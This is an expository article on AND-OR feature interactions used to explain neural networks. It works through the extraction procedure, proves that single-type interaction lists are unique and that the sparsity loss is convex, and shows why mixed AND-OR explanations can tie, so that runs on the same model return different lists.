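# Non-unique explanations: why one model can yield different sets of feature interactions

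## What a feature interaction is and how it is extracted

Feature interactions explain a neural network's output as a short list of effects, each belonging to a set of input features. The same extraction method can return two different lists for the same network and input. In *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024) ran such a method twice on the language model BERT, changing only the optimisation's starting values. About a fifth of the strongest interactions appeared in both lists.

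A neural network turns an input (a sentence, say) into an output (the probability that the sentence is a favourable review) through a very long chain of arithmetic. Anyone with the network's files can inspect the arithmetic, but it does not read as reasons. Many explanation methods respond by giving each part of the input one number for its importance; the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is a well-known example. One number per word leaves out how words combine. The words "cats" and "dogs" do something in "It is raining cats and dogs!" that they don't do in a sentence about pets. An interaction therefore attaches its number to a set of words. (The Shapley value turns out to be a summary of such numbers: it shares the effect of each set equally among the set's members.)

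The AND-OR version of feature interactions comes mostly from Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (Li and Zhang, 2023) sets out the extraction procedure, and its core has hardly changed since. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) applies the procedure to language models whose answers change with the wording of a prompt, and *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (2026) applies it to networks with some of their parameters removed.

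### Masking the input

Researchers extract feature interactions from measurements of how a model's output changes when parts of the input are removed. A researcher first chooses a set N of n input variables, which are units of the input that can be kept or removed, such as words, phrases or image patches. For every subset T of N, the researcher keeps the variables in T and masks the others by replacing them with baseline values that represent missing information. For text, *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) replaces a word's embedding (the vector that represents the word inside the model) with a fixed baseline vector. For three-dimensional objects made of points, *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, 2026) moves the points of a masked part to the centre of the point cloud.

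Each such input is a masked sample, written x_T. Since every variable is either present or absent, n variables give 2^n masked samples, from x_∅, with everything masked, to x_N, the original input. The model assigns each masked sample a single number, the score v(x_T). For classifiers and language models, the score is usually the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct class or of the predicted next word. For example, p = 0.5 gives a score of 0, and p = 0.9 gives about 2.2.

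The explanation is based only on these 2^n scores, not on the model's layers or neurons. The scores depend on the baseline, so a different way of blanking out a word can change every number computed later. The amount of computation doubles with each added variable, so researchers rarely use many more than ten. Lou and colleagues pick ten words from a prompt and keep the rest fixed as background, so their interactions describe only those ten words in that setting.

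### AND interactions and OR interactions

An AND interaction is an effect on the output that appears only when every variable in a set S is present. Its size is what remains of the score after subtracting everything that the smaller subsets of S already account for:

$$I_{\text{and}}(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(x_T)$$

Here |S|, the order of the interaction, is the number of variables in S. The quantity is also known as the Harsanyi dividend, after John Harsanyi, who introduced it in a 1963 paper on bargaining. Chen and colleagues illustrate it with the set {raining, cats, and, dogs}. Four words have 16 subsets, so the formula combines 16 scores. It adds the score with all four words present, subtracts the four scores with three present, adds the six with two, subtracts the four with one and adds the score with none. If the model has learned the idiom, the result should be a large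 number that pushes the output towards "heavy rain". Masking any one of the four words removes the whole effect.

An OR interaction is an effect that appears when at least one variable in the set is present. Li and Zhang's example is "I think this movie is boring and disappointing". Either adjective alone tells a sentiment classifier that the review is negative, and to remove the effect one has to mask both. The formula is

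$$I_{\text{or}}(S)=-\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(x_{N\setminus T})$$

where N∖T means all variables except those in T. This is the AND formula with "present" and "masked" swapped and a minus sign in front. An AND effect measures what is gained by adding words to a blank input. An OR effect measures what is lost by deleting words from the full one.

With two variables the sums are short enough to do by hand. Writing v(T) for v(x_T):

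- I_and({1}) = v({1}) − v(∅), and likewise for {2}
- I_and({1,2}) = v({1,2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅)
- I_or({1}) = v({1,2}) − v({2}), and likewise for {2}
- I_or({1,2}) = v({1}) + v({2}) − v({1,2}) − v(∅)

Now suppose that one model needs both words before its score rises from 0 to 2, while for another model either word suffices.

| Model | v(∅), v({1}), v({2}), v({1,2}) | AND effects of {1}, {2}, {1,2} | OR effects of {1}, {2}, {1,2} |
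|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both words | 0, 0, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 2 | 2, 2, −2 |
| Either word suffices | 0, 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, −2 | 0, 0, 2 |

The −2 in the last row's AND column is a correction and doesn't mean that the two words work against each other. The AND list already assigns 2 to each word, so without the −2 the total would be 4 instead of 2. An OR interaction describes the same behaviour without a correction.

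### Why each type alone gives a single answer

Both columns of effects rebuild all four scores exactly. This is the exact match property, and it holds for any number of variables. For AND interactions, the score of a masked sample is the sum of the effects of all sets that are wholly present:

$$v(x_T)=\sum_{S\subseteq T}I_{\text{and}}(S)$$

with I_and(∅) = v(x_∅). For OR interactions, it is v(x_∅) plus the effects of all sets that have at least one member present.

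Lou and colleagues prove the AND case by substituting the definition of I_and(S) into the sum and grouping the terms by masked sample. The score of any smaller subset L of T then appears once for every set S that contains L and is contained in T, with alternating signs. If T has k more variables than L, those signs add up to (1 − 1)^k = 0, so only v(x_T) remains.

Conversely, no other list of AND effects matches the scores. There are 2^n scores and 2^n unknown effects, which can be solved for from the bottom up. The fully masked sample determines the effect of the empty set. Each sample with one word present then determines that word's effect, each sample with two words determines that pair's effect, and so on. Each sample adds exactly one new unknown, so the linear map from effects to scores is invertible. The argument for OR interactions starts from the full input instead. Masking a set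 L lowers the score by exactly the sum of the OR effects of the non-empty subsets of L, so masking one word determines that word's effect, masking two determines the pair's, and so on. Li and Zhang prove uniqueness for OR interactions and credit the AND case to earlier work. The AND inversion is standard mathematics that is also used outside this group. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026), for example, applies it to inputs whose features move from a baseline to a counterfactual value.

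A researcher who fixes the model, the input, the baseline and one type of interaction gets the same interaction values every time, with no optimisation. This list of values is identifiable, meaning that the data and the criteria in use determine it uniquely. The disagreement between runs must therefore arise at a later step.

### Why mix the two types

Using both AND and OR interactions can shorten the list needed to explain a model. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that recognises the sky whenever any one of many blue patches is visible. One OR interaction captures this rule. Expressing it with only AND interactions requires one for every non-empty subset of the patches, so ten patches need 1,023. Their effects have alternating signs but are all the same size, so none is small enough to drop.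 Likewise, expressing a strict AND over ten variables with only OR interactions requires 1,023 of them.

Li and Zhang believe that a network's output is a mixture of both kinds of relationship (they put it as a belief, and do not derive it), and they look for the combination that gives the most concise list. To do so they divide every score into a part that AND interactions explain and a part that OR interactions explain. In the notation that later papers use, this split is

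$$v_{\text{and}}(x_T)=0.5\,v(x_T)+\gamma_T,\qquad v_{\text{or}}(x_T)=0.5\,v(x_T)-\gamma_T$$

with a separate adjustable parameter γ_T for each of the 2^n masked samples. The AND effects now come from v_and and the OR effects from v_or, by the same two formulas as before.

The two parts always add up to v, so the γ terms cancel, and Chen and colleagues prove that the match stays exact for any values of γ. Even a badly chosen split therefore fits exactly, so the fit cannot help to choose the split. There are still 2^n scores but about twice as many effects to explain them, and many different lists of effects reproduce the scores equally well.

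The choice therefore falls to a second criterion, the sparsity loss, which is the sum of the absolute sizes of all effects:

$$\min_{\{\gamma_T\}}\ \sum_{S\subseteq N}|I_{\text{and}}(S)|+|I_{\text{or}}(S)|$$

In the model for which either of two words suffices, setting every γ to zero assigns half of each score to each part. The AND effects are then 1, 1 and −1, the OR effect of the pair is 1, and the loss is 4. Setting γ to +1 on the three samples with a word present assigns the full scores to the AND part and raises the loss to 6. Setting it to −1 on those samples assigns the full scores to the OR part, which leaves a single interaction and lowers the loss to 2. All three splits match the four scores exactly, and no exact explanation can have a loss below 2 because the effects must add up to a rise of 2.

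The loss measures the total size of the entries, although the researcher wants few nonzero entries. Statisticians have long used the same substitution in regression, where it is called the lasso, because minimising a sum of absolute values tends to drive many terms to zero and is far easier than minimising a count.

### Small errors and the cut-off

Two further steps shorten the list, and the first deals with noise. An interaction of order k combines 2^k scores, so noise in the scores accumulates. Chen and colleagues show that the variance of the effect is 2^k times the variance of the noise, or 16 times for the four-word idiom and 1,024 times for a set of ten words. The optimiser may therefore subtract a small error term from each score before splitting it. The limit on this term is a subjective choice. Li and Zhang allow up to 5% of the gap between the scores of the full input and the fully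 masked one, Chen and colleagues 2%, and Lou and colleagues 1%. When error terms are used, the match is exact only to within that tolerance.

The other step is to apply a cut-off. Most effects are near zero, and researchers keep only the salient interactions, those strong enough to count as part of the explanation. The cut-off rule also varies. Chen and colleagues keep every effect larger than 5% of the strongest one in one experiment, and a fixed number of the top-ranked effects in others. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold at 2% of the average gap between full and fully masked scores. An interaction near the threshold can be kept under one rule and dropped under another, even when the two lists of effects are identical.

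### The whole procedure on one sentence

For "It is raining cats and dogs!", with its six words as input variables, the extraction goes like this.

1. Choose a baseline embedding for masked words and a score, for example the log-odds of the label that the model assigns to the sentence.
2. Build the 64 masked samples, from six blanks to the complete sentence, run the model once on each, and store the 64 scores. The model has no further part in the process.
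3. Create 64 parameters γ and 64 error terms, and give them starting values. Li and Zhang usually start from zero, so that each score begins split down the middle. (Different starting values at this step are what separated the two BERT runs.)
4. Compute the AND effects from v_and and the OR effects from v_or, 64 of each counting the empty set, and add up their absolute sizes.
5. Change the γ values and error terms so as to lower that sum, clip any error term that exceeds its allowance, and recompute. Repeat until the sum stops falling.
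6. Rank the effects by absolute size, apply the cut-off, and report the survivors. If all goes well, the AND interaction {raining, cats, and, dogs} is near the top.

Analysing ten words takes 1,024 runs of the model, compared with 64 for six words. In Lou and colleagues' work, the subsequent optimisation takes another 30 to 60 seconds per prompt on an ordinary processor.

The extracted lists of interactions are short. Lou and colleagues report 50 to 150 interactions per prompt. Zhang and colleagues tested image classifiers, a point-cloud network and about ten language models of up to 14 billion parameters. The average number of salient interactions ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 across models, out of roughly 2,000 candidates for the language models. When they used only the 100 strongest effects to rebuild the scores on all masked samples, about a thousand scores, the result accounted for 99.7%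 of the variation. However, this tests only one list against the model, and a list from another split could fit equally well.

### The proof that interactions are sparse

A loss that rewards short lists will tend to produce short lists, so the shortness could be an artefact of the procedure. The main theoretical answer is a theorem in *Where We Have Arrived*, by Ren, Gao and colleagues, that limits how many AND interactions can be salient. It applies to interactions computed directly from the score v, with no split and no optimisation. The theorem needs three conditions. Let ū(m) be the average rise in the score, relative to the fully masked input, across all masked samples with exactly m variables present.

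- No interaction involves more than M variables, where M is smaller than n.
- The average ū(m) does not fall as m grows. Showing the model more of the input makes it, on average, at least as confident.
- Confidence does not collapse under masking: for any m′ ≤ m, ū(m′) is at least (m′/m)^p times ū(m), for some positive constant p. With p = 1, a model that is shown half the words must keep at least half of the rise.

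In the proof, each average ū(m) is a weighted sum of the total effects of the interactions of each order, so conditions on the averages restrict those totals. Ren and colleagues show that the total for each order grows no faster than a polynomial in n, while the number of possible interactions grows exponentially. If every salient effect is larger than some threshold τ, the limit on the total also limits the number of salient effects.

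The paper acknowledges a gap in that last step. Positive and negative effects can cancel, so a modest total can be the sum of many large effects. The bound therefore includes a factor of 1/|η|, where η is the share of the effects that remains after cancellation, and it becomes weak when η is small. The three conditions don't keep η away from zero, so one has to extract the interactions to measure it.

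Ren and colleagues checked the conditions on 1,000 ten-word sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, using three language models: OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and Aquila-7B. Between 84.5% and 89.9% of the sentences met the monotonicity condition, and the constant p was about 0.9 to 1.5. The models had on average 29 to 51 salient interactions per sentence, compared with a bound of 184 to 293 and a maximum of 1,024. Interactions were also sparse in the sentences that failed the monotonicity condition, with averages of 43 to 80 salient interactions, although the theorem does not cover these sentences. With M set to 9, the cap on order excluded only the interaction among all ten words.

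For some functions, sparsity fails outright. Ren and colleagues' examples include a network that judges whether a string of digits contains an odd or even number of ones, an output that follows a sine wave, and an output full of random noise. Sparsity also fails for the sky detector when only AND interactions are available.

In a later paper, *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give the bound as growing like n^ξ/τ, with ξ between 1.9 and 2.2 in practice. Zhang and colleagues (2026) drop the cap on order and use two criteria, monotonicity and a smoothness requirement that limits how abruptly the average gain from one more variable may change. Their bound covers AND and OR interactions together, but it still depends on cancellation, and they acknowledge that they have not derived how η behaves. Instead, they measured η and found it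 was above 0.1 for 96.6% of the language-model samples and 86.9% of the image samples, which is decent evidence that the missing derivation is harmless for the networks they tried.

The theorem helps only a little with the disagreement between runs. The 2023 version covers the AND list of a single function v, which was already unique. After the split there are two functions, v_and and v_or, whose shapes depend on where the optimiser ended up, and the theorem's conditions have to be checked separately for each. The result can be extended to OR interactions by swapping "present" and "masked", but the conditions must then hold for the swapped function as well, and a function with few AND interactions can have a great many OR interactions. Most importantly, every version of the bound limits how many interactions are salient but doesn't determine which ones they are. Two explanations with 40 interactions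 each, out of some 2,000 candidates, can both be well under the bound and have no interactions in common.

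## Why one function has many exact explanations

Each type of interaction alone gives a unique list, but allowing both doubles the number of unknowns without adding any scores. For ten words, Chen and colleagues have 2,048 interactions to explain 1,024 scores.

### Counting the surplus

Part of this surplus is just double labelling. The AND effect and the OR effect of the empty set are both constants that apply to every masked sample, so only their sum matters. A set with one member also gives the same function under either label, since "every word in {boring} is present" and "at least one word in {boring} is present" pick out the same samples. One run can report the word's effect as an AND interaction, another can report it as an OR interaction, and a third can divide it between the two, without any real disagreement. (A comparison that keeps the two types apart will still count these as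 different interactions.)

If each of these functions counts only once, n + 1 entries disappear from the total of 2·2^n.

| Variables | Scores | AND and OR interactions | Different functions among them | Surplus over the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| 5 | 32 | 64 | 58 | 26 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 2,037 | 1,013 |

The surplus is the number of independent ways to change a list without changing any score. Each change can be any size, so even a surplus of one gives infinitely many exact lists.

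With two variables the single surplus direction is easy to write down. Let x_1 be 1 when the first word is present and 0 when it is masked, and likewise for x_2. With ∧ for AND and ∨ for OR,

$$(x_1\wedge x_2)+(x_1\vee x_2)=x_1+x_2$$

If AND and OR each count as 1 when true and 0 when false, their sum for a pair of words equals the number of those words present: 0 with neither, 1 with one and 2 with both. We can therefore subtract an amount t from each word's own effect and add t to both the AND effect and the OR effect of the pair without changing any score. We call this change a swap. For two words, swaps can turn any exact list of effects into any other.

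Every swap preserves the exact match, so the sparsity loss has to determine how much to swap. Chen and colleagues justify the loss by Occam's razor, since people usually regard the simplest explanation as the most faithful. Whether the loss can determine the amount depends on the function, as three small examples show. The first function comes from Chen and colleagues. The losses, the other two examples and the general rules below don't come from the papers but follow from the definitions by arithmetic.

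### A function for which the loss decides

Chen and colleagues use this function of five variables to show that different splits give different lists:

$$f(x)=(x_4\vee x_5)+(x_3\wedge x_4)+(x_2\wedge x_3)+(x_1\wedge x_2\wedge x_3)$$

One list follows the formula term by term, with three AND interactions, {1,2,3}, {2,3} and {3,4}, and one OR interaction, {4,5}. All four have an effect of 1, so the loss is 4. The other list uses only AND interactions. It has the same three AND terms but replaces x_4 ∨ x_5 with x_4 + x_5 − (x_4 ∧ x_5), for a total of six interactions. Five have an effect of 1 and one has an effect of −1, so the loss is 6.

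A swap with t = 1 on variables 4 and 5 turns the longer list into the shorter one. It removes the two single effects, cancels the −1 and creates an OR effect of 1.

No exact list has a loss below 4, because f rises from 0 to 4 between the fully masked input and the full one, and the effects have to add up to that rise. Only one exact list has a loss of 4, so minimizing the sparsity loss gives a single explanation for this function. If the effects sum to 4 and their absolute sizes also sum to 4, none of them can be negative. The samples with only variable 1, 2 or 3 present score 0, so every effect that applies there must be zero, including every OR interaction that involves any of these variables. Apart from single variables, the only OR interaction left is {4,5}. Variables 4 and 5 each score 1 alone, and they also score 1 together. If either had a positive effect of its own, the pair would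 score more than 1, because no negative effect can make up the difference. The OR interaction must therefore be exactly 1, and this also fixes the AND effects.

### A function for which it can't decide

Suppose a score measures how negative a film review is, and "boring" and "disappointing" each add 1 to it, whether or not the other word is present. The function is x_1 + x_2.

| Words present | Score | Two separate effects | One AND effect and one OR effect |
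|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "boring" | 1 | 1 | 0 + 1 |
| "disappointing" | 1 | 1 | 0 + 1 |
| both | 2 | 1 + 1 | 1 + 1 |

Both lists have two interactions and a loss of 2, but they share no interactions. In the first, each word has its own effect and the two words don't interact. In the second, there is one effect when at least one negative word is present and another when both are, and neither word has an effect of its own. A reader who saw only the second list might conclude that the model had learned something about the pair.

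Partial swaps are tied with these two lists as well. After a swap of size t, the single effects are 1 − t and the two pair effects are t, so

$$\text{loss}=2\,|1-t|+2\,|t|$$

which is exactly 2 for every t between 0 and 1. Halfway along, the list has four interactions of size 0.5. The loss is only a stand-in for the number of interactions, and here it does not even favour two interactions over four.

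The same flat stretch appears in the split parameters. Setting every γ to zero gives the two separate effects, each divided equally between its AND and OR labels. Lowering γ from 0 to −0.5 on the two samples with one word present gives the AND-plus-OR list, and the loss stays at 2 throughout. Where a run stops on this stretch depends on the optimiser and its starting values.

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* describes the procedure's output as "the sparsest set" of AND-OR interactions. But x_1 + x_2 has two sparsest sets by number of interactions, and infinitely many by the loss that the procedure minimises.

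### Exclusive or

Ties aren't inevitable. For example, a model that reacts when exactly one of two words is present scores 0 with neither word, 1 with either word alone, and 0 with both. This could happen if each word were a negation and two negations cancelled out.

| List | Effect of each word alone | AND effect of the pair | OR effect of the pair | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND only | 1 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
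| OR only | −1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| OR minus AND | 0 | −1 | 1 | 2 |

A swap of size t, starting from the AND-only list, gives a loss of

$$2\,|1-t|+|t|+|t-2|$$

The last two terms add up to 2 for any t between 0 and 2 and to more outside that range. The first term is zero only at t = 1. The list in the bottom row is therefore the loss's only lowest point. Every run that reaches the minimum returns this list, whatever its starting values.

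### A lower bound, and which lists reach it

The first two examples reach the lowest loss that any exact list could have, and this floor can be read directly from two scores. In the full input every non-empty interaction applies, since all members of every set are present. In the fully masked input none applies. The difference between the two scores is therefore the sum of all the effects:

$$v(x_N)-v(x_\emptyset)=\sum_{S\neq\emptyset}\big[I_{\text{and}}(S)+I_{\text{or}}(S)\big]$$

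A sum of absolute values is never smaller than the absolute value of the sum, so the loss cannot fall below |v(x_N) − v(x_∅)|. It equals this bound exactly when all the nonzero effects have the same sign. If a function has several exact lists that meet this condition, those explanations tie for the lowest loss.

The bound and the loss in *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* both exclude the empty set, but Li and Zhang include it. The empty set's AND and OR effects must add up to v(x_∅), and one can split that constant between them without changing any other effect. Including the empty set therefore raises the lowest possible loss by |v(x_∅)| and does not change which lists are tied.

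Whether the bound can be reached depends on the scores. If every effect is positive, revealing another word never lowers the score, so a single masked sample in which an extra word does lower it rules out an all-positive list. With exclusive or, revealing the second word lowers the score from 1 to 0. The lowest loss is 2, even though the bound is 0.

Reaching the bound doesn't guarantee a tie, since there may be only one list whose effects all have the same sign, as with Chen and colleagues' function. But ties can involve larger sets of words and can occur without any single-word effects. Suppose a model reads three words and its score depends only on how many are present: 0 for none, 2 for one, 3 for two and 5 for all three. One exact list has an OR effect of 2 for the trio and an AND effect of 1 for each of the three pairs. Another has an AND effect of 2 for the trio and an OR effect of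 1 for each pair. Both lists have four interactions and a loss of 5, and again they have no interaction in common.

### Ten additive inputs

The number of tied lists grows quickly with the number of variables. If ten words each independently add 1 to the score, the plain explanation has ten separate effects and a loss of 10. Replacing the separate effects of any two words with an AND effect and an OR effect of the pair still gives ten interactions, all equal to 1, and a loss of 10. The same replacement works for further pairs, as long as no word belongs to more than one pair.

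| Pairs formed | Ways to choose them |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 45 |
| 2 | 630 |
| 3 | 3,150 |
| 4 | 4,725 |
| 5 | 945 |

There are therefore 9,496 tied lists of ten interactions each, even though this is about the simplest possible function of ten words. Mixtures of these lists are also tied, although they contain more interactions.

Many of the 9,496 lists are completely different from one another. A round-robin tournament for ten teams has nine rounds, in which every team plays once per round and no fixture repeats. If one reads each round as a way of pairing ten words, the nine rounds give nine lists with no interaction in common. The ten separate effects make a tenth. Someone could run an extraction ten times, get an exact match and the lowest possible loss each time, and never see the same interaction twice. (Whether any real optimiser would land on these particular lists is a separate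 question.)

The count depends on the ten effects being equal, which no trained network will satisfy exactly. If one word adds 3 and another adds 1, a swap of size 1 leaves the first word with an effect of 2 and replaces the rest with an AND effect and an OR effect, each of size 1. The total size is still 4, but the list now has three interactions instead of two. With unequal effects, choosing the list with the fewest interactions would therefore select the separate effects, but the loss is still the same for both lists. A little noise in the scores would not remove this tie, because the identity behind the swap has two terms of size 1 on each side, whatever the scores are.

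### Explanations with effects of both signs

Real explanations seldom look like these additive examples. Zhang and colleagues measured η, the share of the effects left after cancellation, which would be 1 if every effect had the same sign. It averaged 0.376 for language models and 0.247 for image classifiers. *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* reports that about half of the high-order interactions (those with four or more variables) are positive and half are negative. Most extracted lists are therefore well above the bound. Either no list with effects of a single sign exists for those inputs, which seems likely, or the optimiser stopped far short of the minimum.

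Ties still occur when signs are mixed, because the swap works on any two words in a longer list. Suppose a list has the lowest possible loss and two of its words have positive individual effects. Subtracting t from each of those effects, where t is no larger than the smaller one, lowers the loss by 2t. Adding t to the pair's AND effect and to its OR effect raises the loss by at most 2t. The swap therefore never increases the loss overall, and since the old list was already at the minimum, the new list is tied with it. The same argument, with the signs reversed, covers two words with negative effects.

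If two words in a list at the minimum have effects of their own with the same sign, at least one other list also reaches the minimum. This is always the case when three words in the list have nonzero effects of their own, because at least two of them must share a sign.

That is a weak requirement for a ten-word sentence. Exclusive or fails to meet it because its best list has no single-word effects, and Chen and colleagues' five-variable function fails for the same reason. Zhang and colleagues found that an image classifier's interaction effects were concentrated in sets of one and two variables early in training, so single-variable effects are not unusual. Most trained networks probably have ties of this kind, though the argument does not establish how large they are. The smaller of two words' effects limits the amount that can move between them. If a network's single-word effects are all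 tiny, its ties barely alter the salient interactions, but if several are strong, they can be replaced by salient pairs.

### The same freedom in additive models

Statisticians encountered a closely related problem in additive models, which predict an outcome by adding up a function of each variable, called its main effect, and sometimes a function of each pair, called an interaction. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* that effects can move freely between the main effects and the interaction without changing any prediction. They draw four such models for the same two yes-or-no variables, and the models seem to contradict one another but give identical outputs.

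Their example with continuous variables is just as short. The model

$$Y=X_1+X_2+X_1X_2$$

seems to have two main effects and an interaction. It can also be written as

$$Y=(X_1+1)(X_2+1)-1$$

which has an interaction, a constant and no main effects. If X_1 and X_2 are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the interaction accounts for a third of the variance of Y in the first form and for all of it in the second.

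Lengerich and colleagues also take AND and OR apart. Let X be +1 when exactly one of the two variables is present and −1 otherwise, so that it is a centred version of exclusive or. Then

$$x_1\wedge x_2=-0.25\,X+0.5\,(x_1-0.5)+0.5\,(x_2-0.5)+0.25$$

$$x_1\vee x_2=+0.25\,X+0.5\,(x_1-0.5)+0.5\,(x_2-0.5)+0.75$$

They conclude that AND and OR contain the same interaction, exclusive or, with opposite signs and combined with main effects. Their formulas explain both of the two-word examples above. Adding the two lines cancels X and leaves x_1 + x_2, so the interactions in an AND effect and an OR effect of equal size cancel. Subtracting the first line from the second cancels the main effects and leaves exclusive or.

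Lengerich and colleagues remove the freedom by purification, which moves everything that main effects can express into the main effects. A list of AND interactions doesn't have this freedom, because an AND effect is zero whenever any of its variables is masked and so can't include part of a single variable's effect. The masked state is the reference value for every effect in an AND list, while an OR list uses the full input. The surplus arises because the combined method uses both references.

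Using AND and OR as the two building blocks also affects which functions look simple. A method that also allowed exclusive or would explain the third example with one interaction and a loss of 1, whereas a method limited to AND and OR needs two interactions. Zhang and colleagues accept that AND-OR interactions "are not the only possible representation" of what a network has learned, and they describe their method as projecting the network's own patterns onto the space of such interactions.

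## How two optimisation runs end at different explanations

Two runs on the same scores can return different lists for three reasons.

- **Separate minima.** The loss has several valleys with higher ground between them. Each run descends into one valley and can't leave it by small steps, even if another valley is deeper. Trying many starting points and keeping the lowest result helps.
- **Tied minima.** The loss has one valley with a flat floor, and the runs reach different places on the floor. Further optimisation doesn't help, since neither result is better than the other.
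- **Unfinished runs.** At least one run stops on the slope, before it reaches a minimum. A longer run or a better optimiser helps.

The sparsity loss can't have separate valleys. This follows from the definitions Chen and colleagues give, though their paper doesn't make the argument. They describe their two BERT solutions as "two local minima with similar loss values", which suggests otherwise. (A local minimum is a point from which no small change lowers the loss.)

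### Why there is only one valley

Each AND effect adds and subtracts scores from v_and, and each of those scores is half of a fixed number plus one γ. An AND effect is therefore a fixed number plus some of the γs and minus others. No γ is ever squared or multiplied by another γ. The same is true of OR effects, and Li and Zhang write both as a fixed matrix applied to the split parameters. The loss then has the form

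$$L(\gamma)=\sum_i \big|a_i^{\top}\gamma+b_i\big|$$

with one term per effect. The entries of each a_i are 0, 1 or −1, and the b_i come from the model's scores.

Take any two settings of the parameters, A and B. At the point halfway between them, every effect is the average of its values at A and B. The absolute value of an average is never larger than the average of the absolute values, so the loss halfway is at most the average of the two losses. The same reasoning works at any fraction s of the way from A to B:

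$$L\big((1-s)A+sB\big)\le(1-s)\,L(A)+s\,L(B)$$

A function with this property is called convex. Suppose a run has stopped at A and B has a lower loss. The right-hand side is then below L(A) for every s above zero, so even tiny steps from A towards B lower the loss, and A was not a local minimum. Every local minimum of this loss therefore has the lowest loss possible. If A and B are both minima, every point on the line between them is also a minimum.

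The error terms don't change this. Li and Zhang add an error term to each score before halving it, so the effects are linear in the γs and the error terms together. Each error term must stay between a lower and an upper limit, and any value between two permitted values is also permitted, so the whole line from A to B stays in the permitted region. The same argument applies to *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?*, which uses the same loss with a 2% limit on the errors and attributes the instability to the "sensitivity of interactions to parameters".

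Strictly speaking, two tied minima are both local minima, so Chen and colleagues' wording is correct if their two losses were exactly equal. If the losses were only similar, the run with the higher one had not finished. Either way, the BERT runs ended at tied minima, or at least one of them was unfinished. (Both can be true of the same problem, since a run can also stop short of a flat floor.)

### How the start selects among ties

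When there is a tie, the starting values can decide which explanation a finished run returns. For the additive function x_1 + x_2, let g be the γ of both one-word samples and keep the other γs at zero. The loss is then

$$L(g)=4\,|g+0.5|+4\,|g|$$

The loss is constant from g = −0.5 to g = 0 and rises on both sides of this range. A run that starts at g = 1 decreases g to 0, which gives the two separate effects. A run that starts at g = −1 increases g to −0.5, which gives the pair's AND and OR effects. Both runs have converged to the same loss.

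### What an unfinished run keeps from its start

Chen and colleagues drew their starting γs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. These values enter the effects the same way noise in the scores does, so each effect of order k starts with a variance of 2^k.

| Order | AND effects of this order, for ten words | Starting variance | Typical starting size (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
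| 1 | 10 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 45 | 4 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 252 | 32 | 5.7 |
| 7 | 120 | 128 | 11.3 |
| 10 | 1 | 1,024 | 32.0 |

The OR effects have the same numbers and variances. For comparison, raising a model's probability from 0.5 to 0.9 adds only about 2.2 to the log-odds.

The average absolute value of a normal variable with mean 0 is about 0.8 standard deviations. Summed over all AND and OR effects of ten words, this makes the expected starting loss at least

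$$2\times 0.8\times\sum_{k=0}^{10}\binom{10}{k}2^{k/2}=1.6\,(1+\sqrt2)^{10}\approx 10{,}700$$

If the score rises by 5 between the blank input and the full input, the loss cannot fall below 5. So the optimiser may have to remove nearly all of what the random initialisation added.

Even a small random remainder can put many spurious effects on the list. Suppose a run removes 99% of the random part of every effect, the strongest real effect is 2, and the cut-off is 5% of that, or 0.1. The leftovers then have a typical size of 0.06 at order five, 0.11 at order seven and 0.32 at order ten. If the model has no real effects in those sets, about 140 leftover AND effects exceed the cut-off, and about as many OR effects. A second run has its own random leftovers, so the two lists would share these entries only by chance. Their overlap could therefore be low even for a function with one best explanation.

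The quality of the fit cannot distinguish between the splits, since they all fit exactly. The loss curve is also unreliable, because it can level off above the minimum. In their worked example, Chen and colleagues use gradient descent, which moves each parameter against the slope of the loss, and repeat the updates "until the loss converges". If the loss is |x|, its slope is 1 or −1 however close x is to zero. With a fixed step of 0.1, a run that reaches x = 0.05 then alternates between −0.05 and 0.05, and the loss stays at 0.05.

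Choosing a step size is harder with many parameters, because some γs enter many more effects than others. For ten words, the γ of the full input enters 1,024 effects, while the γ of a sample with five words present enters 64. A step that is small enough for one may be far too slow for the other. Steps that shrink over time solve the bouncing, and some optimisers adapt the step for each parameter, so none of this proves that the BERT runs were unfinished, but a level loss curve can't rule it out. Starting every γ at zero, as Li and Zhang usually do, avoids leftovers from random starting values, although starting at zero is also a convention.

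### Averaging two runs

Convexity provides a test that needs little computation. The test averages the complete lists from both runs, before any cut-off, effect by effect. The averaged list matches the scores as well as the original two do, so it is also a valid explanation, and its loss can be calculated.

If the loss at the average of the two solutions is lower than both of the original losses, neither run had reached the minimum. If all three losses are equal, both runs may have reached the minimum, but a convex loss can also be constant between two points above it. If the two runs had different losses, the one with the higher loss had not reached the minimum, regardless of the loss at the average.

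When an effect has the same sign in both lists, averaging does not reduce its contribution to the loss. When the effect is p in one list and q in the other, with opposite signs, the values partly cancel, and the reduction is the smaller of |p| and |q|. The averaged list's loss is therefore the mean of the two losses minus the sum of these reductions, so two finished runs can never give an interaction opposite signs. A reader can tell from the two lists alone that at least one run was unfinished if a set of words has a positive AND effect in one list and a negative AND effect in the other.

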